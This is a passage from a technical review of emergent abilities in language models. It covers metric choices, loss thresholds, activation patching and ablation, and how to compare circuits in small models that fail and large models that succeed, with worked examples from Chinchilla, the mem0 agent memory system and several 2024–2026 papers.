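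Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenge this explanation more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, reporting that some thresholds remain under continuous metrics. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. They then plotted scores against training loss instead of model size. On each of 12 benchmarks, the points from all three models fell on nearly the same curve, so a small model did about as well as a large one with the same loss.

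On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its scores began to climb. These four were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions; C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese; and the English and Chinese versions of the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The question format does not seem to be the cause, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest instead that the four benchmarks are harder.

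For MMLU and C-Eval, they repeated the analysis with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score. For one question, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. With four options, a model that always gives each one 25% scores:

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.75

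On four-option questions, a model that gives every option a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that is always certain of option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1.5 if A is right a quarter of the time. Neither model uses the question. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 merely by becoming less overconfident, and only a score below 0.75 shows that it has learned something about the questions. The Brier score of Du and colleagues' models improved before the tipping point but fell below 0.75 only after it.

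Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. They infer from the size of the numbers that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If they are right, and their rebuttal depends on this, only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smaller models had not begun to learn them.

Du and colleagues found that scores start to improve once loss falls below 2.2, but they improve gradually rather than jumping. They did not test GSM8K with a continuous metric. Because GSM8K requires an exact final answer after several steps of reasoning, a thresholded score could account for some of its flat stretch. The value 2.2 applies only to their tokenizer and mixture of texts.

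Their result still matters for comparisons by size. When every model in a suite trains on the same number of tokens, loss falls with size roughly as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the lowest loss that any size could reach and N₀ is a constant. A loss threshold η then corresponds to a size threshold:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

More training data would lower the loss at every size and so move the boundary to smaller models.

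Two other papers report evidence of abrupt change under continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time in a small transformer, and argues that a metric artefact would not produce this. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that runs with different seeds can form two separate clusters under a continuous metric.

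### How an average can hide a jump

Continuous scores can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose a benchmark tests ten skills, and a model either has a skill completely or lacks it. If each of ten successively larger models has one more skill than the last, the average score rises in a straight line, even though each skill appeared suddenly.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that something like this explains why average loss falls so smoothly. In their theory, a model's knowledge consists of indivisible units called quanta, each of which is a fact or a skill that the model has either learned or not. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first. The theory assumes that the chance of needing the k-th quantum on a given token is proportional to k^−(α+1). If a model has learned the first n quanta, its avoidable loss comes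 from all the later ones:

avoidable loss ∝ (n+1)^−(α+1) + (n+2)^−(α+1) + … ≈ a constant × n^−α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and avoidable loss falls as N^−α. Researchers observe this smooth curve, although in the theory it is made up entirely of sudden steps.

The group first tested this explanation on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Some subtasks were far more common than others in the training data. Average loss fell smoothly as the networks grew, but each subtask had a rough minimum network size below which networks did not learn it. The researchers had built the task to fit the theory, so this result shows only that the explanation can work.

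The pattern was less clear in real text, where Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. For some tokens, loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several. They interpret this to mean that most tokens depend on several quanta, though a single skill that gradually improves would produce the same pattern. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accurately predicts how fast loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

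Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for abrupt changes that smooth loss curves conceal. They trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on each digit of each answer. Grouping the digits by the shape of their loss curves recovered their positions (thousands, hundreds and so on), because the model learned different positions at different times. The grouping did not isolate the digits that required a carry, which made up only 51% of even the best group.

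The researchers then divided each change in loss into parts due to movement along particular directions in the model's parameter space. A digit may become easier because the model learns several things at once, and this method can separate their effects. Grouping digits by these partial curves produced a group in which 97% of the digits required a carry. More than a third of the groups changed abruptly after the ordinary loss curve had levelled off, and ordinary loss curves showed none of these changes.

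These changes happen over training in very small models, and nobody has shown that the same holds between models of different sizes. A sudden change in one direction also may not be visible in the model's behaviour, since changes in other directions can offset it. Still, a researcher studying addition who averages over all sums could miss when a model learns to carry. Scoring sums with and without carries separately could reduce that risk.

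Combining different questions in one score can hide real jumps or create false ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that mixing easy and hard questions can produce an apparent threshold even when a model improves smoothly on each group.

### Where the mechanism appears

For interpretability, the main consequence is that accuracy can jump at a different model size from the one at which a mechanism first appears. Suppose a family of models produces 10-token answers, and a new mechanism in the second-smallest model raises the chance of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.7. Exact match rises only from 0.1% to 2.8%, which is easy to overlook. If the same mechanism then becomes more reliable in larger models, exact match could rise from 11% to 35% between the fourth and fifth. A researcher who compares those two models because the score jumps there would be looking for a new mechanism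 that doesn't exist. Comparing the smallest model with the largest would reveal the mechanism, but not the model size at which it first appeared.

A model may also have the mechanism long before it affects the score, because the model lacks something else the task requires. If a model carries digits correctly 90% of the time but writes its answer in the required form only 5% of the time, it can score no higher than 5%. A larger model that has learned the form might score 80% with the same carrying mechanism. Comparing the two would then locate what the smaller model lacked, which may have little to do with arithmetic.

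Accuracy can also rise before the mechanism of interest appears. Smaller models might memorise common sums and only larger ones learn a general method for adding, with no visible break in accuracy as size increases.

A larger model may have learned a task gradually even when scores jump between model sizes. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined BIG-Bench tasks on which fully trained models show a breakthrough at some size, and found from checkpoints that models picked up these tasks gradually during training.

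### Measuring success in models that seem to fail

A researcher can find out whether a failing model has any ability at all by letting it try many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed PassUntil for this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The model keeps generating answers to one question until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The group usually set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts.

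Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on tasks that included writing short programs and guessing film titles from emojis. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with size. They followed a formula of the same form as the one for exact match:

success rate = exp(−c × N^−α)

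Using only the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the group predicted that the 2.4-billion-parameter model would solve 5.987% of the programming problems at a single attempt, and it solved 5.990%. This was their most accurate prediction. For the emoji task, they predicted 0.31% and the model achieved 0.26%, an error of 19%. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Lourie and colleagues, which found that only a minority of scaling laws for task performance extrapolate reliably.

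PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options will soon pass. The group had to remove film titles that are common words, such as "It", for the same reason. Stopping at the first success also inflates the estimated success rate on average. If the true rate is 0.001, the average estimate would be about 0.007, because a lucky early answer produces a very high estimate. Giving every model the same large number of attempts avoids this bias but takes more computation.

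On five of eight tasks in which models had to pick up unusual patterns from examples, success rose faster with size than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues proved that multi-step reasoning, a popular explanation for emergent abilities, would have the opposite effect. If success at each step follows the formula, success at the whole task speeds up less than the formula predicts, because the hardest step increasingly limits overall improvement.

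Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain two circuits for the same task. Each improves according to the formula, but at a different rate, and the overall curve bends when the faster-improving circuit overtakes the other. A curve based on two circuits fitted the data better, which isn't surprising because it has four adjustable constants and the original has two. Hu and colleagues call their test of this idea superficial. If the idea is right, models on either side of the bend should rely on different circuits, which interpretability research could check.

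### Which scores to plot

Before choosing a failing and a successful model, a researcher should plot the pass-or-fail score for every available model size, along with the number of questions and a margin of error. They should plot the probability of the right answer beside it, preferably on a logarithmic scale so that changes among very small values are visible. If a task has several acceptable answers, the probability of one reference answer will understate how often the model succeeds, so repeated sampling is a better measure.

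For multiple-choice questions, the plot should also show the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose that, as models grow, the probability of the right option rises from 0.01 to 0.04, while the probability of the only wrong option rises from 0.005 to 0.08. (The remaining probability goes to tokens that aren't options.) The larger model is four times as likely as the smaller one to produce the right answer, but it now gives the wrong answer a higher probability. Du and colleagues make this objection to studies that track only how well models predict the correct option. The logit difference avoids the problem because it compares the right and wrong options directly.

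In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much the wrong options matter. They tested five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On a set of difficult science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1, that share fell to about 40%. Accuracy followed compute even less closely, and the Brier score did no better than the rescaled probability. A continuous metric is therefore not enough to make progress look smooth or predictable. Researchers also need to check whether a change in score comes from the probability of the right option,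 the wrong ones or both.

Longer answers need to be scored token by token. Patel and colleagues give a model a complete solution written by an expert and record its predictions for each token. They then calculate statistics such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five, giving more weight to rare tokens or to those where the model is uncertain. In tests on 18 models and six difficult benchmarks, they used a combination of these statistics to rank models on benchmarks that weren't used to fit it. The average rank correlation with the models' actual accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. The best single statistic reached only 0.62, even when the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

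When researchers compare models of two sizes, the token-level scores may be more useful than the combined ranking. They can show that a small model predicts most of a solution well and goes wrong only where it must carry a digit or recall a formula, so researchers can begin by examining the model's internals at those steps. But the model receives the expert's earlier steps before predicting each token. It may predict the last line of a proof perfectly and still be unable to produce the first, so these scores cannot replace a test in which the model writes the whole solution itself.

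Researchers should keep the prompt fixed within each plot and repeat the plot with other prompts. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) defines emergence as a property of a model family, a task, a metric and a prompt taken together. If a small model fails with only an instruction but succeeds after two worked examples, it already has much of what the task requires, and the larger model's advantage may lie in interpreting the instruction.

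These plots can change which models a researcher should compare. If the logit difference on sums with carries stays near zero up to 1 billion parameters and then begins to rise, the natural pair is the models just below and just above that point, even if both score zero on exact match. If it rises steadily across the whole suite, no pair separates models with the ability from models without it, and the researcher should trace the mechanism through several sizes. The internal interventions should also be measured with a continuous score.

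## Searching for a mechanism at each model size

To find the internal difference between a model that succeeds at a task and a smaller one that fails, researchers start with the successful model, where they can learn what mechanism to look for. The failing model is harder to study because most methods for finding circuits measure how an intervention damages or restores a correct answer, and a failing model produces few correct answers.

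### The search procedure

A search usually has four steps:

1. Find the circuit in a model that succeeds. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching whole layers first, then single heads and MLPs, and finally the connections between individual components. At this stage, pairs of prompts that differ in one detail are the most informative.
2. Describe each part by what it does. "Head 18 in layer 24" identifies a part of one model only. "A head that carries information from the text of the right answer to the final position" describes something that other models might also have.
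3. Search each smaller model afresh, with the same method, prompts and criteria.
4. Test the result on held-out items, which the search did not use.

The last step matters more as models grow, because there are more chances for a false positive. Suppose 1% of irrelevant heads pass a test by luck. A search of Pythia 70M, which has 48 heads, would produce about 0.5 false positives on average, while a search of Pythia 12B, which has 1,440 heads, would produce about 14.

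Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, searched up to 1,920 heads per model for a signal that the model was about to abandon a correct answer. To correct for searching so many heads, they shuffled the labels 200 times and recorded the best score of any head each time. A head's score on the real labels had to beat 95% of those best scores.

### Why heads cannot be matched by layer and number

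Heads in the same layer add their outputs together, so their order has no effect. Random initial weights and training determine which of them becomes, say, an induction head. Head 5 in one model therefore has no special relation to head 5 in another. Layer numbers correspond only loosely, since layer 12 is the last layer of Pythia 160M but only halfway through Pythia 410M. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found that even in models of similar size, different layers were decisive for choosing the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

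One head in a small model may also correspond to several in a large one. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares heads that help interpret ambiguous words in Pythia 14M and Pythia 410M, which has 16 times as many heads. The heads in the larger model behaved more consistently when the word's position or part of speech changed, possibly because several of them have overlapping functions.

Researchers therefore label heads by function in each model separately. In their Pythia study, Bayat Makou and colleagues did this by recording where each head attended. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads with the induction pattern belonged to the core shared by the circuits for rare and common words.

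An attention pattern is only a clue to function, though, so researchers also need to ablate the heads. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports mismatches in both directions. At an early checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, a group of heads that would later attend to the first token barely did so, yet removing the group lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations relative to matched controls. At an early Pythia checkpoint, previous-token heads had the expected pattern but no measurable function.

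The smaller model may also do the task differently. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that models with about 1 billion parameters differ even in the type of attention pattern that carries the signal for indirect object identification. A search only for the large model's parts would miss such an alternative, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the small model has no mechanism for the task.

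### Four possible findings in a failing model

A search of the failing model can lead to four different conclusions about a part that the successful model uses:

| Finding | Measurements that point to it |
|---|---|
| Absent | Neither a probe nor a search of components finds it, although the same method finds something known to be there |
| Present but too weak | A component favours the right answer by a small margin, and little opposes it |
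| Present but unused | A probe finds the information, but removing it does not change the output |
| Present and overridden | A component clearly favours the right answer, but others favour a wrong answer more strongly |

Researchers can tell a weak part from an overridden one by calculating how much each component adds directly to the logit difference, because the logits are, apart from a rescaling, a sum of contributions from all the heads and MLPs. If one head contributes +0.3 and the rest contribute anything from −0.5 to +0.5 depending on the prompt, the head is too weak to decide the answer. If one head contributes +3 and the rest contribute −4, they override it. Researchers can then check the diagnosis by strengthening the suspected part, which is one kind of restoring test.

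Aamir and Bin Adil studied eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered a factual question, and a user then objected. The researchers looked for a direction in the residual stream that separated cases where the model switched to a wrong answer from cases where it kept the right one. They measured this separation by the probability that a randomly chosen switch scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen non-switch, so 0.5 is chance. They required at least 0.70 on questions not used to find the direction.

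No model below 7 billion parameters reached this level. In the Qwen2.5 family, the score rose from 0.617 at 3B to 0.778 at 7B, then fell to 0.720 at 14B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.710. As a positive control, the researchers used the same method to find a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one. It scored 1.000 in every model, so the method worked in the small models.

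This shows that the small models lack a usable direction of this kind, but they also give up correct answers, so they must do so by some other means. Even at 7B, removing the direction lowered the rate of switching by only 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3), or about a quarter. Removing the unusable direction from the 1.5B model lowered it by 2.1 points, with an interval from a 5.9-point fall to a 2.1-point rise. These intervals overlap too much to establish a difference between the two models.

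A small model may fail because the mechanism is present but too weak. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave models questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" with four lettered options. All the models could name the colour when asked without options, so any failure came from choosing the letter. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. But at steps 100,000 and 200,000 the right letter was only slightly ahead of the others, and the lead widened with further training. A model with such a weak preference would pass a test that compares only the four letters, but could fail one that requires it to write the answer.

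A model that answers incorrectly may still contain the right information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model reported the wrong one of several competing values, a probe on the last layer still identified the right value with 73.9% accuracy, 37 times the rate expected by chance. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) similarly pairs probes with yes-or-no answers about cause and effect to tell whether a wrong answer reflects missing information.

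A probe can show that a failing model contains relevant information, but not whether the model uses it. The information might influence the output too weakly to correct it, or other components might outweigh it. To show that the model doesn't use the information, researchers also have to remove it and check that the output stays the same.

A model that fails can still contain a working mechanism that is overridden. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on closing the right number of parentheses in a line of code. All seven closed one or two correctly, but every GPT-2 model scored 0% when the line needed four. The researchers converted each component's output into a separate prediction and found that some attention heads were accurate on several versions of the task, even in models that failed. In CodeLlama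 7B, a single head was right almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%.

They then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by up to 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. They strengthened the same heads for every version, and accuracy on one and two parentheses stayed high, so the change did not simply make the model favour longer answers. However, the test items differed from the training items only in a three-digit number, so the result may not extend to ordinary code.

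GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, did not recover on the four-parenthesis version even with 60 heads strengthened. GPT-2 Medium did recover, although each model has only one head that is accurate on this version. Rai and colleagues could not explain the difference. Finding a reliable head in a model that fails therefore does not show that overriding is the whole cause of the failure.

### Measuring effects inside a model that fails

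In activation patching, researchers often express an effect as a share of the difference between two unpatched runs. The "clean" run supplies the activations, and the "corrupted" run, on an altered prompt, receives them:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully reproduced the clean result. The measured quantity can be the logit difference, and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also uses the log-probability of either answer. The division is meant to make models comparable when their logits have different ranges.

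The formula becomes unstable when a model barely separates the two prompts, because the denominator is then close to zero. In the made-up examples below, the logit difference is the logit for the clean prompt's answer minus the logit for the corrupted prompt's answer. The patch raises it by 0.3 each time:

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, succeeds | 4.0 | −4.0 | −3.7 | 0.04 |
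| Small, barely separates the prompts | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Small, prefers the wrong answers | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.5 |

The same shift looks negligible in the large model and enormous in the first small one. In the second small model, a patch that helps the right answer gets a negative score. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) fixes the sign by dividing by the denominator's absolute value, and replaces a zero denominator with 1. A higher score then always means a better answer, but small denominators still inflate the scores.

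Averaging per-item ratios can make this worse. Suppose a patch gains 1 where the clean run gains 4 on one item, and 0.3 where the clean run gains 0.1 on another. The ratios are 0.25 and 3, which average 1.63. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) instead divides the average gain by the average reference gain, which gives 0.65/2.05, or 0.32. This limits the influence of single items but does not help when the average reference gain is near zero, as it may be in a failing model. In that case, the raw shift in logits with a margin of error is more informative.

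Published results can be hard to interpret. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching any layer of a 1.6-billion-parameter model gave a normalised effect of about 1, and 1.38 on control items, so the result cannot show which layer matters. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average effect on the items of interest was 0.32, but the spread was ±0.96.

A patch can also seem to repair the model when it actually damages it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that merely disrupts the model may push all its probabilities closer together. That would lower the wrong answer's logit and improve the logit difference. Researchers can detect such damage by checking the two logits separately and by patching unrelated components for comparison.

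Using probabilities avoids that error but makes models of different sizes hard to compare. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit raises a probability of 30% to 76%, but a probability of 0.2% to only 1.5%. A component that adds the same amount to the logit in both models would therefore seem much more important in the model that already does better. The choice of measure can also change which part of a single model looks important. In a GPT-2 XL experiment in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the relative effect of MLPs at the last token of a sentence's subject was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference.

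Ablation can also make a component seem less important than it is. When researchers remove a head, "backup" heads sometimes compensate for part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backups compensated for about 70% of a head's effect, so ablation revealed only 30% of it. If larger models have more backups, ablation will understate the importance of their components more.

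### What is lost by tracing only correct answers

Many researchers avoid these problems by examining only the items that a model gets right. Wiegreffe and colleagues, for instance, patched only between prompts that the model answered correctly. This makes sense for studying how a successful model works, but it creates three difficulties for comparing models of different sizes.

The small model's correct answers may be mostly luck. Suppose it can solve 10% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will get about 32.5% right, and more than two-thirds of those answers will be guesses. A circuit traced on them would mainly show how the model guesses, for example by preferring the letter A.

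Models of different sizes also answer different questions correctly. Small models tend to get the easier ones right, so a difference in the circuit between sizes could come from the difficulty of the questions rather than the size of the model. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the models on questions that all of them answer correctly, though there may be few of these.

Most importantly, analyzing only correct answers excludes the failures. A component that supports the correct answer may determine the output on easy items but be outweighed on hard ones, and only the hard ones would reveal what opposes it. Researchers can trace the circuit on correct answers first, then measure the same components on wrong ones.

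### Chinchilla: a circuit in the successful model only

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, show what researchers can and cannot learn from the successful model alone. They studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The model must work out which option is right and then produce its letter. They tested three sizes, scoring either the letter or the text of the answer:

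| Model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The researchers calculated the direct contribution of each component in the 70B model to the correct letter's logit on six topics that the model handled well. Of the 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. Copying the activations of these 45 components from a prompt with a different correct answer recovered most of the model's performance on that answer.

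The "correct letter" heads were the most informative. They attend from the final position to the letter of the right option and copy it. They depend on "content gatherer" heads, which bring information from the text of the right option to the final position. The correct letter heads seem to identify the letter partly by the option's position in the list and partly by the specific letters A to D. When the researchers replaced A to D with random letters, a simplified version of the heads' attention still recovered a third to a half of the loss.

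They did not look for any of these heads in the 1B and 7B models. Besides accuracy, they report only a synthetic test on these models, in which the question names a token and the model must choose the option containing it. Both models failed, although the test requires no factual knowledge. Their loss was ln 4 (about 1.39), the same as guessing evenly among four letters, so they had learned to answer with one of the letters but not how to choose the right one.

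The 7B model scores better by text than by letter, which suggests that it has some of the knowledge it needs but fails to link an option to its letter. Its loss on the synthetic test makes even a weak but helpful preference for the right letter unlikely. But the correct letter heads could still be absent, receive no useful input or be outweighed by other heads. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) later found that models first select an option and then connect it to its letter, so it is worth checking whether the 7B model completes the first stage and fails at the second.

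The study also does not show that the task requires a large model. Lieberum and colleagues think the ability probably appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard. Wiegreffe and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation because the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 performed well above chance on their multiple-choice tests.

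### Agent memory: a search at several sizes

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, repeated the search at each size. They studied assistants that store facts about a user between conversations. The memory system mem0 calls a language model for three separate operations:

- Write extracts facts from a conversation.
- Manage compares a new fact with a stored one and chooses to add, update, delete or do nothing.
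- Read answers a question from the stored facts.

Errors can be hard to notice. In one example, Qwen3 0.6B replaced a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while the 8B model left the car fact unchanged.

To find circuits, the researchers used transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for a model's MLPs. Each transcoder consists of many features, of which only a few are active at once, and each feature ideally responds to one recognisable concept. For each operation in each model, Mao and colleagues traced how features influenced the next token on 200 correctly handled prompts. They used 70% of these prompts to find the features that recurred most often. On the other 30%, they set the top ten to zero and measured the change in the probability of the model's chosen token. They did the same with random active features from the same layers. The difference between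 the two average changes is the causal gap:

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

At 0.6B, only the Manage circuit had a detectable effect. The 95% interval for its gap runs from 0.198 to 0.321, while the intervals for Write and Read include zero. All three circuits had clear effects at 4B, and they emerged in the same order in Gemma 3. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can route memories before they can reliably extract or use the facts in them. They did not test Qwen3 1.7B, so the change could occur anywhere between 0.6B and 4B.

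In models of 4B parameters and up, Write and Read share a cluster of late-layer features that Mao and colleagues call a hub. The hub is in layer 35 of the 4B model, layer 34 of the 8B model and layers 38 and 39 of the 14B model, so a comparison by layer number would have missed the correspondence. When they copied the hub's activations between unrelated Read prompts in the 8B model, 110 of 200 predictions changed, but never to the other prompt's answer. They infer that the hub helps the model rely on the supplied context and does not store the answer.

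They also argue that memory prompts use a special direction within this hub. The evidence is inconsistent, because adding the direction at the same strength in the 8B model shifted the preference for the remembered answer by +0.10 in one experiment and by −2.30 in another.

The circuits can help locate errors. For each of 193 wrong answers from the 8B model, the researchers removed the features of each operation in turn and picked as faulty the operation whose removal most changed the answer's probability. This method was right in 76.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the full record, a difference of six cases. The method's accuracy was 57.1% for the 4B model and 70.4% for the 14B model.

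The order in which the circuits appear depends partly on the memory system. Mao and colleagues repeated the search with A-MEM, whose Write operation produces keywords, a summary and tags instead of free sentences. A-MEM's Write circuit already had a sizeable causal gap at 0.6B, so they claim the order only for mem0. They suggest that restricting the possible outputs makes a circuit detectable in smaller models. That could also explain why mem0's Manage circuit appears early, since Manage has only four possible outputs.

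The method also holds attention patterns fixed and traces only the path through the MLPs, so it could miss a mechanism that depends on where the heads attend. The 0.6B model must have some way of writing and reading, because with mem0 it recalled 54% of the facts and answered 34% of the questions correctly. The 4B model answered 56.2% of the questions correctly.

Using only ten features at every model size understates the circuits in larger models. The Write gap at 8B rises from 0.224 to 0.358 with 100 features, and at 14B from 0.351 to 0.426 with 50. It hardly changes at 4B. Part of the apparent decline after 4B therefore comes from larger models spreading the same work over more features. Mao and colleagues report this check only for the three larger models, so a circuit spread over many features at 0.6B could also have been missed.

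A separate test removed a larger set of Write and Read features while the whole memory system was running. Fact recall at 0.6B barely changed, from 54.0% to 53.6%, which supports the idea that the features do little there. But recall at 4B also fell only slightly, from 83.8% to 79.4%, even though the causal gaps were largest at that size. At 8B it fell from 90.0% to 24.0%, and at 14B it rose from 92.2% to 96.8%. The effect on a single token evidently does not reliably predict how much the whole task depends on a circuit.

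Differences between transcoders are a smaller concern. The transcoders for the 0.6B and 14B models were of a sparser type than those for the 4B and 8B models. When Mao and colleagues changed the transcoder type for Gemma 3 4B, the Write gap fell from 0.29 to 0.20 and the Read gap from 0.33 to 0.22. A change of that size could distort comparisons among the larger models but would not by itself reduce a gap of 0.697 to 0.004.

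## Removing a mechanism from large models and restoring it in small ones

Once a search finds a part that the successful model seems to use and the failing model seems to lack, researchers can test it with two interventions. Ablating the part in the successful model shows whether that model needs it. Adding or strengthening the part in the failing model shows whether its absence or weakness explains the failure. Ablation alone cannot show this. For example, ablating a head that tracks word order might ruin a large model's arithmetic even if the small model has an equally good head and fails for another reason.

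### Four combinations of results

| Ablation in the successful model | Restoring test in the failing model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drops | Performance recovers | The large model needs the part, and its lack or weakness explains at least some of the small model's failure |
| Performance drops | No recovery | The large model needs the part, but the small model also lacks something else, or cannot use the part in the form supplied |
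| No drop | Performance recovers | The large model has a backup for the part, or the intervention works by a route that the large model does not use |
| No drop | No recovery | Nothing suggests that the part matters, though a backup in one model and a second fault in the other could hide its role |

Heimersheim and Nanda compare backups to an OR gate. If either of two heads can do a job, ablating one changes little, but supplying either one to a model that has neither restores the behaviour. Ablating both would show that the large model depends on them.

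*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model with its instruction-tuned version and provides examples of both of the first two rows. One task was to write in capital letters when instructed. Ablating a few attention heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little. Some neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, had a large effect in both tests. Sun and colleagues infer that the heads collect and pass on a signal they cannot create themselves.

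Recovery is often partial, so it helps to report how much of the difference between the models a repair removes:

share of gap closed = (accuracy after restoring − accuracy before) / (successful model's accuracy − accuracy before)

If a repair raises a failing model's score from 10% to 50% and the successful model scores 90%, the repair closes half the gap. The shares of the gap closed by repairing different parts need not add up to 1, since some parts work only in combination.

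Even when restoring one part of a model repairs a failure completely, the repair may depend heavily on other parts. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head first copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the pair by raising the logit for "Prize". Copying only the neuron's activation from a successful run restores the answer, because that activation already includes the effect of the head's copying. In the extreme case, copying the last layer's output would repair any failure without explaining it.

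Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by copying a component's weights instead of its activations. The component must then compute its output from the inputs it receives in the failing model. In the capital-letters task, copying activations mainly identified heads and neurons in the middle layers, while copying weights more often identified neurons in early layers. The two methods identified few of the same components.

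### Why a large model's activations do not fit a small one

The residual stream of Qwen3 4B is wider than that of Qwen3 0.6B, so researchers cannot copy an activation directly from one to the other. Equal widths would not solve the problem, because two separately trained models can encode the same information along different directions. Researchers use several substitutes for direct copying.

One way to restore a mechanism in a small model is to strengthen parts that the failing model already has, as Rai and colleagues did with reliable heads in GPT-2 XL. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) multiplied planning features by five in models that failed. This method can show that a part is too weak, but it cannot supply a missing part.

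Attention patterns are easier to transfer because they have one number for each pair of positions, whatever the model's width. Researchers can copy a pattern between models that split the text into the same tokens, including checkpoints of one model, or set it by hand. Both methods change which positions a head copies from, but not what it copies from each position, and researchers still have to choose which head receives the pattern.

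A third option is to train a map that translates one model's activations into another's. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) includes 18 pairings in which the donor model has more layers than the recipient, such as Qwen2.5 3B (36 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers). A map trained on the task itself might learn to produce the right answers, and a researcher could mistake the map's own effect for the donor's mechanism. Training the map on unrelated text reduces this risk.

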